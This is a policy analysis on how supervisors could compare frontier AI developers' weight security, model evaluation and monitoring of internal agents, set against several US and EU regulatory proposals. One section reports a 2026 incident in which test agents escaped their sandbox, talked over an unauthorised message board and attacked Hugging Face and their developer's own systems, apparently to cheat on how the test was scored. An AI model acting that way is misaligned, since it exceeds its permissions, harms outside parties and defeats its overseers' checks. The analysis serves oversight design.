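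The AI Office has continued to work on enforcement and internal use. In November it briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement and on trends in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### State laws and voluntary testing in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on developers publishing information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the think tank CSIS, explains that both laws require developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. New York requires these reports within 72 hours. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since approved a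 law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

These laws make comparisons like SaferAI's easier, because more companies must publish documents on the same subjects. They reveal less about what happens inside a company, and even in Illinois, audits could be compared only if every auditor asked the same question. Incident reports are also hard to compare, since a company that monitors its models closely will probably find more incidents than one that barely monitors them.

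A federal executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. CAISI could therefore run the same test on models from all five, including xAI, which was missing from METR's exercise. But it cannot require a company to take part or to fix any problems it finds.

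Other parts of the government have been more forceful. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare. The government can evidently delay a release, but it has not said what a developer must do to avoid a delay. Without such a standard, a company that came last in a comparison would not know whether it had to improve.

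### Examination by the government

In August 2026 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a system much closer to bank supervision. The system would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test each developer's models, and an oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine the developer's safety practices. Both the tests and the examinations would cover internal deployment.

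ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its safety framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. This matters for a horizontal review because five companies can each follow their own frameworks while one framework demands far less than the others.

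The proposal would also require developers to file uniform reports on how far they have automated their own AI research. Every quarter, they would report figures such as the share of their computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person checks. The regulator would define how to measure these figures, so a supervisor could compare developers and ask, for example, why people check 40 per cent of AI outputs at one and 2 per cent at another. Developers would also have to report any major change within four business days.

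If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum standard by requiring it of everyone in the next cycle. This might spread good practice faster than the ECB's optional compendium, but the leading developer could have reasons both to reveal a new safeguard and to hide it. It might gain if the requirement cost its rivals more, or it might keep quiet about a safeguard that it did not want to be required to maintain. ARI says that the regulator should use its own judgement rather than just copy industry practice, which would help if all the developers' practices were inadequate.

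Of the American proposals, this one would most easily produce a true comparison, at least while the government did all the examining. But it would not guarantee one, because ARI does not say whether the same examiners would visit every developer or whether developers would learn how they compared. It is also still a blueprint without statutory language.

### Competing private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead make the largest developers hire private verifiers licensed by the government. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in committee in September.

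Each very large developer would choose a verifier to assess its safety practices, including its internal use of models. The verifier would have access to the developer's records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the verifier would send the same report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these assessments, but each verifier would propose its own tests, metrics and methods.

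One official would therefore receive a detailed report on every very large developer. But the reports might not be comparable, because verifiers could ask different questions and, like US bank examiners, differ in strictness.

Letting developers choose their verifiers adds a bias that random assignment would not. Suppose the strictness of three verifiers varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example of five firms. A developer that knows which verifier is most lenient and hires it would score about 7 points higher, on average, than one that picks at random. Developers with weak security have the most reason to do this, so they could be the hardest to detect.

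King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees competition as one of the bill's strengths. Verifiers would build reputations, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor or biased work. He also argues that leaving methods to specialists would let the methods change as AI changes, which is a serious advantage over rules that fix a test in law. But King emphasises speed, competence and price when he describes what developers want from a verifier, and a lenient verifier could offer all three. Keeping verifiers strict would therefore have to depend mainly on the threat of losing their licences.

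It would still be useful for verifiers to use different methods in model evaluations, more so than in checking access to weights. But each developer might have only one verifier, so the Under Secretary would have to relay any warning.

The Under Secretary could make the reports much easier to compare by requiring every verifier to answer the same few questions in addition to its own. The bill also allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments to validate earlier findings, which could help check whether two verifiers had applied the same standard. But this work would take staff, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the office responsible. The fees the office would collect from developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them.

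The bill is also unclear about how it would enforce recommended repairs. A developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to respond to recommendations, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report. The same fine might not apply if it left a repair undone, though later regulations might settle this. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use, but only when there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

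Some developers might escape verification because the requirement applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion without earning any revenue, and recommends that the requirement apply to companies that meet either threshold. Such a company might be the most important one to include in a horizontal review, because it would have powerful models and no customers to notice problems.

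The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of law. Replacing several sets of rules with one could make companies easier to compare, but states would find it harder to add a common test missing from the federal system.

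### A body run by the industry

A third option is a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google proposed such a body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan, which was then under review in the White House. Thomas had suggested the idea in April and has since published a more detailed design than any of these.

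In Thomas's design, every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules. Its enforcement staff would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass its tests. It could impose extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the government would handle major violations. A single staff could ask all the developers the same questions, so this design could make it easier to compare them than the FRONTIER Act would.

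Thomas expects the body to pay for expertise that an ordinary agency could not afford. He suggests about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. He acknowledges that Congress could in principle give a government regulator the same freedom to set pay.

The companies could end up controlling their own supervisor. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where they outnumber industry members 12 to 10. New independent members would need support from both independent and industry members. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the government could write its own. Thomas also thinks that developers would want their rivals examined, since the same rule may cost one company much more than another.

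That last argument is weaker when a rule would burden every developer about equally, because none would gain much from proposing it. The government's power to write the rule itself is a better protection, but only if officials are willing to use it. Thomas notes that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and relies on the industry body's board for independence from politics. This arrangement depends on the government to restrain the industry and on the board to resist political pressure from the government, and either might fail.

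A body that reviews several AI developers would probably need the backing of a government prepared to stop a release, just as the nuclear industry's institute needed a government prepared to act at Peach Bottom.

The other main objection is that established companies could use the rules to keep out new competitors. They might favour tests that they already pass, or set the threshold for membership so that it burdens a rival but gives it no vote. Thomas would let the government set the threshold, include start-ups that train frontier models and elect the industry's board members instead of giving each company a seat. He also argues that taking part would cost little compared with training such a model. This is probably true of membership fees, but having to delay every release by three months could hurt a start-up with one product much more than it would hurt Google.

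Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that it would not depend on any single developer. But Google both supplies computing power and develops AI, so some of the body's funding would still come from a company it examines.

| | Same questions to several developers | Inspection | Repairs | Comparisons shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, to check compliance | Deep access to models, weaker access to companies | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | No stated requirement |
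| ARI's blueprint | Yes | Government examiners | Yes | Annual aggregate report |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the Under Secretary standardises assessments | Private verifiers chosen by developers | Mostly recommendations, except in emergencies | Redacted reports on individual developers |
| Thomas's industry body | Yes | The body's own examiners | Yes, with a right of appeal | Left open |

### What reviewers may reveal

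A supervisor that can collect confidential information may not be free to share it. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets and source code. It could still tell a company that three of its four peers require a colleague's approval before anyone copies the model weights, but it would find it harder to justify describing one peer's security system in enough detail for others to replicate.

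Courts may also ask whether a disclosure is necessary. In a 2024 German case about trade secrets in a competition investigation, the Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the investigation's needs against commercial confidentiality (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A supervisor following similar reasoning would probably share a practice without naming the company that used it.

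Comparisons are harder to keep secret if the supervisor uses them to punish a company that lags behind. Suppose the Commission wants to fine the company where 700 people can copy the weights, and cites the other four companies' answers as evidence. Under the implementing regulation, the accused company would receive redacted copies of the documents cited against it. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts could normally read the whole file unredacted, under strict conditions. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but the four peers might still answer the next questionnaire more cautiously. The Commission could reduce this problem by relying on evidence that the company broke a rule, rather than on how its peers behaved.

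Removing names may not keep each company's data confidential when there are so few companies. Suppose a public report stated that five developers devote an average of 30 per cent of their research computing to autonomous AI work. A developer whose own figure was 10 per cent could calculate that the other four averaged 35 per cent. If the report covered only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. ARI would keep the quarterly filings confidential and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive.

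Competition law matters most for an industry body, because its members would be rivals agreeing on how to run part of their businesses. Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. An exception limited to safety would still need careful boundaries, since an agreement to finish certain tests before release could become an agreement about when to release.

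A government supervisor can avoid some of this by collecting answers from each company separately, so that the companies don't need to talk to one another. The supervisor could still help them collude, for instance by revealing that none of them had yet adopted an expensive control. It would do better to share such a finding together with a deadline for fixing the gap.

In the United States, people can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting materials. But because the exemption covers material "disclosed to the Under Secretary", it may not cover a comparison that the Under Secretary's own staff wrote from those reports. The exemption also applies only to the federal law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, so someone might try to obtain them under a state's records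 law. Congress could close both gaps by explicitly protecting comparisons and any copies held by states.

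## How a review of security, evaluation and internal deployment would work

Suppose an authority with the necessary legal powers sends examiners to five frontier developers. "Security", "evaluation" and "internal deployment" are too broad to examine, so the examiners would first have to turn each into a question that all five companies can answer in the same way from their own records. No supervisor appears to have published such questions for AI developers, so the examiners would have to draw on bank examiners, security specialists and the companies' accounts of what has gone wrong.

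### Security

Examiners could ask which people and programs were able to copy the weights of the company's most capable model, released or not, on a given date, and whether the company would notice if one of them did. Counting only employees would miss programs that hold passwords and keys.

The examiners would request an access list generated by the storage system, the copying logs for the past three months, and every report from outsiders the company had hired to attack it. They might then pick 20 copies from the logs and trace who approved each one. They could compare companies by the number of people and accounts with access and by the share of copies that a second person approved. The time each company took to notice a simulated intrusion would be a useful third measure, but only if the authority hired one team to attack all five companies with the same budget and instructions, because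 a company that hired better attackers might otherwise look worse.

A review could compare developers' security using the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 stops even their top-priority operations.

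RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed minimum measures for each level. At level 2, a company keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. At level 3, it also gives fewer people access, requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, and frequently checks whether an intruder has already got in. It also gives a well-funded outside team its designs and code and asks the team to break in.

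RAND defined the levels by attackers and not by what other companies do, so a review that used them could find all five developers inadequate. But RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that experts often disagree about whether a real system meets such requirements. The levels are also cumulative, so a company that lacked a single level 2 measure would strictly remain at level 1, however good its other defences were. A review would be more informative if it compared companies measure by measure and used the levels to decide which measures matter. For example, RAND's level 2 does not consider threats from insiders, so the number of employees with access becomes important mainly at level 3.

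Outsiders can only guess how secure the companies are. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but noted that none had said so publicly. The companies' own security standards don't help much. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's "High" standard is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company meets it, and doesn't specify which attackers it is meant to stop.

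A company where 700 people can copy the weights lags behind peers where 50 to 90 can. A company that lets one person copy them without approval falls short of a supervisory expectation based on level 3, even if its peers do the same. A company that needs three weeks to produce an access list may be in the worst position, because it probably wasn't monitoring who had access before the examiners asked.

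RAND has since extended its levels to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build better models. These are harder to protect because they are spread across an organisation. A first review should probably leave them out, since it is much easier for a company to list who can open a file than who knows an idea.

### Evaluation

For evaluation, examiners could ask how the company tested what its latest model could do, when it finished testing, and who could have stopped the model's use or release based on the results. They would request the settings and dates of every test, the date staff outside the testing team first used the model, and the records of the decision to use or release it.

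The effort testers put into getting a model to succeed, called elicitation, matters as much as which tests they run. A model that fails a task once may succeed with better tools, more attempts or more time to reason. The Future of Life Institute grades elicitation separately from the tests. Examiners with access to the settings could divide the largest amount of reasoning allowed in testing by the largest amount available to any customer or employee. A result below one would mean that some customer or employee could get more out of the model than the testers did.

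Examiners also need to compare tests run under similar conditions. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines the model with an interface, safety filters and a particular use. Test results can differ greatly between the two. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one model's tendency to attack computer systems during a security test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Suppose one company tests a bare model and finds that it misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, while another tests an equally risky model inside its product and finds 0.05 per cent. An examiner who compared the two figures would penalise the company with the more demanding test. Each company should therefore report results for both the bare model and the full system.

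The second measure is the number of days between the first broad use of a model by staff and the end of testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI drew criticism for admitting that outside testing had finished after staff began using a model broadly. A compulsory review would obtain the same dates from companies that have not disclosed them.

The power to halt a release is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of its executives. It also wants OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes the group as making recommendations to its leadership, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Formal powers may go unused, so examiners should ask which releases or internal launches safety staff opposed in the past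 year and what happened next. If a company reports no objections, its launches may all have been safe, or its staff may have been afraid to object, and examiners would have to interview staff to find out.

Reviewers could reasonably expect a company to finish testing before broad internal use and to let someone outside the team launching the model delay the launch. A company would be a laggard if it failed either expectation or if its test results had no bearing on its decisions. The Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of the company's danger thresholds to deployment decisions.

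### Internal deployment

For internal deployment, examiners would ask what AI agents can do inside the company without a person's approval, and who would notice if they did something harmful. They would need a list of every kind of work in which agents use tools, including training, evaluation and everyday coding. For each kind, the company would state what the agents can access, which monitors cover them and who approved the arrangement. Examiners could then pick several recent uses and alerts, and check the approvals for the uses and what staff did about the alerts.

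The share of agent activity that a company reports monitoring depends on which activity it counts. Suppose a company's agents work for a million hours in a month, 800,000 on coding and 200,000 on research. The company monitors 95 per cent of the coding and none of the research, where it may have turned off other safeguards. It can truthfully report that it monitors 95 per cent of coding, although its overall coverage is only 76 per cent. A second company that monitors 80 per cent of both would look worse on coding, but its research coverage and overall coverage would be higher. Examiners should therefore compare each company's lowest coverage in any kind of work as well as its total.

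A company can also monitor everything and still miss misbehaviour. AISI found that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Examiners could run each company's monitors on the same recorded examples of misbehaviour and count how many they catch. They could also compare how long each company took, after a serious alert, to get a decision from someone with the authority to stop the work.

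Permissions are harder to compare, because one company may reasonably give its agents more access than another. Reviewers would learn more by asking what share of agents can reach the internet, obtain passwords or change the systems that monitor them, and whether a named person approved each permission. A company would most clearly lag behind the others if it had no complete list of its agents' uses, or if it gave agents wide permissions in work that nobody monitors.

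### What a review could have found before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

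OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in one of the cyber tests, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and it rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response understood the significance of the agents' messages. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

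If examiners had asked OpenAI about internal deployment that spring, they would probably have found the gap in monitoring. OpenAI was monitoring most of its agents' internal coding and many of its large training runs, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. Examiners could have seen this from a list of agent activities and the monitors on each, without special insight into how the models might behave. They would have had reason to ask about these evaluations, because they ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

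It is less clear how much that monitoring would have helped. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But after studying the incident, OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this sort of behaviour, so the ones it had in June might have done worse.

Examiners could also have found weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings. They might have asked several employees who would decide whether to stop a run if an agent communicated outside its test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

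A review would have been much less likely to find the software flaws that the agents used, since even the software's maker did not know about some of them. Examiners could have asked whether the agents' isolation depended on a single service, but that question is easier to think of now than it was in the spring. They might also have underrated the test itself, since OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers get. Judged only on elicitation, the test would have scored well. Examiners should therefore ask how securely a company contains its tests whenever they ask how demanding those tests are.

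It is also uncertain whether comparing companies would have shown that OpenAI lagged behind. The gap would have stood out if the other four had monitored their evaluations, but if none had, the lack of monitoring would have counted as a finding only if companies were expected to monitor such work. METR's exercise earlier in the year had covered monitoring at OpenAI, but its public report did not compare the companies. The review would also have needed to cover unreleased models. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover it.

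Most of what is public about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its plans to prevent another. A finding might not have been enough, since some of OpenAI's staff already knew that something was wrong. Unlike the staff's observations, an order from an outside authority with power over the company could have required it to stop the tests.

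### How long a review would take

The Federal Reserve usually begins preparing for an examination 8 to 12 weeks before it starts, and sends its letter to the bank within 60 days of the end of fieldwork. If fieldwork takes 4 weeks, which is an assumption, a review by this method would take

8 + 4 + 60/7 ≈ 21 weeks

at the shortest, and 12 + 4 + 60/7 ≈ 25 weeks at the longest.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. A company releasing models at that rate could release one or two more between the start of a review and its final letter, so test results for a model may be out of date before the company receives the letter. Findings about the company, such as how many people can copy the weights or what the rules are on who can halt a release, are less affected because these need not change with each release.

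Internal deployment can change even faster. OpenAI's agents posted their first request on a message board on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face's systems began 60 days later, on 11 July. An examiner who finished fieldwork on 12 May could have sent the letter on 11 July and still met the Federal Reserve's deadline. Supervisors of AI developers would need a way to order urgent repairs during fieldwork, without waiting for the comparison.

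They could also run shorter reviews. The Federal Reserve has an expedited examination for single banks that has fewer objectives, uses three to five examiners, replaces the formal entry letter with an email, and involves little or no testing of individual transactions. Four examiners could run a similar review of five AI companies by spending two days at each. The durations in the right-hand column are illustrative.

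| | Full review | Short review |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8–12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Fieldwork | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Results to companies | Up to 60 days | 2 weeks |
| Total | About 21–25 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Scope | All three practices | One question about one practice |

METR's investigation of the July incident suggests that this pace is possible. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their report four weeks after they first arrived. OpenAI had invited them for two days, then twice asked them back, partly to give them more complete data. They studied only one company, with its cooperation, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but a narrower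 one could establish basic facts sooner.

A short review leaves out much of the checking that shows whether a company follows its policies. It works best for questions that companies can answer from existing records. After the July incident, for instance, a supervisor could have asked the other developers within days whether they monitored their own cyber evaluations, and had the answers by early September.

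Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep assessments of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also think that reviewers should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions change. A supervisor might examine access to model weights once a year, run a short review after a serious incident, and treat a finding about agents' permissions as out of date once the company changes those permissions. Companies would have to report such changes, and the supervisor would have to check that they did.

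### Two rounds

Supervisors would have few agreed standards to judge the companies against, so they would probably need two rounds of review. In the first, a single team would visit every company and make no formal findings, much as in one of the Federal Reserve's topical studies. Supervisors would then write expectations and examine the companies against them in the second round.

If the first round needed no formal letters, preparation and fieldwork would take 12 to 16 weeks. Writing the expectations and consulting on them would take another 9 weeks, and a full second round would take 21 to 25, for a total of 42 to 50 weeks. Dangerous weaknesses should be dealt with sooner, so the supervisor should announce before the first round which findings would lead to an immediate order, such as that a single employee can copy the weights without leaving a record.

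The expectations should rest on more than what most of the companies already do. RAND's levels support requiring a second person to approve copying, because this helps stop disloyal employees. Where no company has a practice, the supervisor may have to rely on evidence from an accident. Before the July incident, the supervisor might have struggled to justify requiring companies to monitor all their evaluations. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever agents use tools in the training or evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The requirement is therefore feasible for at least one company, and the incident is a good reason for it.

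Security might need only one round, because specialists have already written down much of what a supervisor would want. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard for AI data centres. But if most companies are still between levels 2 and 3, level 3 would be a more useful first expectation. RAND has also outlined ways to make companies follow security standards, from government enforcement to certification by an industry consortium. The first round would be most useful for internal deployment, because it has no comparable set of levels.

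### Anonymity among five companies

The ECB could publish a chart with a bar for each of 107 banks without revealing which bank was which. With five AI developers, removing the names would hide very little. Three well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to identify any one of five companies, while identifying any one of 107 banks would take at least seven. Often a single fact would be enough. If a report mentioned a company whose agents had attacked another firm during a test, most readers would know which company it meant.

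Supervisors can make companies harder to identify by reporting each practice separately, without labels that carry over between sections. If a report lists "Company C" under security, evaluation and internal deployment, anyone who recognises it in one section can read its results in the other two. Supervisors can also publish the weaknesses that all five companies share, which don't single any of them out. Adding smaller developers would make the group larger, but the frontier companies would still be easy to recognise, and the comparison would be less fair.

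These methods reduce the risk of identification but don't remove it, because staff move between the companies and journalists already know a lot about them. A supervisor should therefore publish only what it would publish with the company's name attached. It could name laggards after the deadline for repairs, when the details would be less useful to an attacker and the companies would have had a fair chance to improve. Before then, it could tell each company privately how it compared with the others.

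### Protecting the results

The file that compares the companies' security would need strong protection, because it would tell a thief which company to attack first.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. But examiners' notes may not be safe on a company's own network. The agents in the July incident gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They might have been able to access notes stored on those systems. Computers that never connect to the company's network or the internet would be safer.

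The supervisor should also record as little as it can. To compare access to weights, it needs to know that 700 people can copy them, but not their names or where the company stores the files. It could leave the detailed evidence with each company and keep only the answers. This makes mistakes harder to correct, because officials checking whether examiners judged two companies by the same standard need to see what the examiners saw. The companies should therefore have to preserve the evidence until the supervisor has settled its findings and confirmed the repairs. The supervisor's own defences also need testing, and the team it hires to attack the five companies could first try to steal the supervisor's files.
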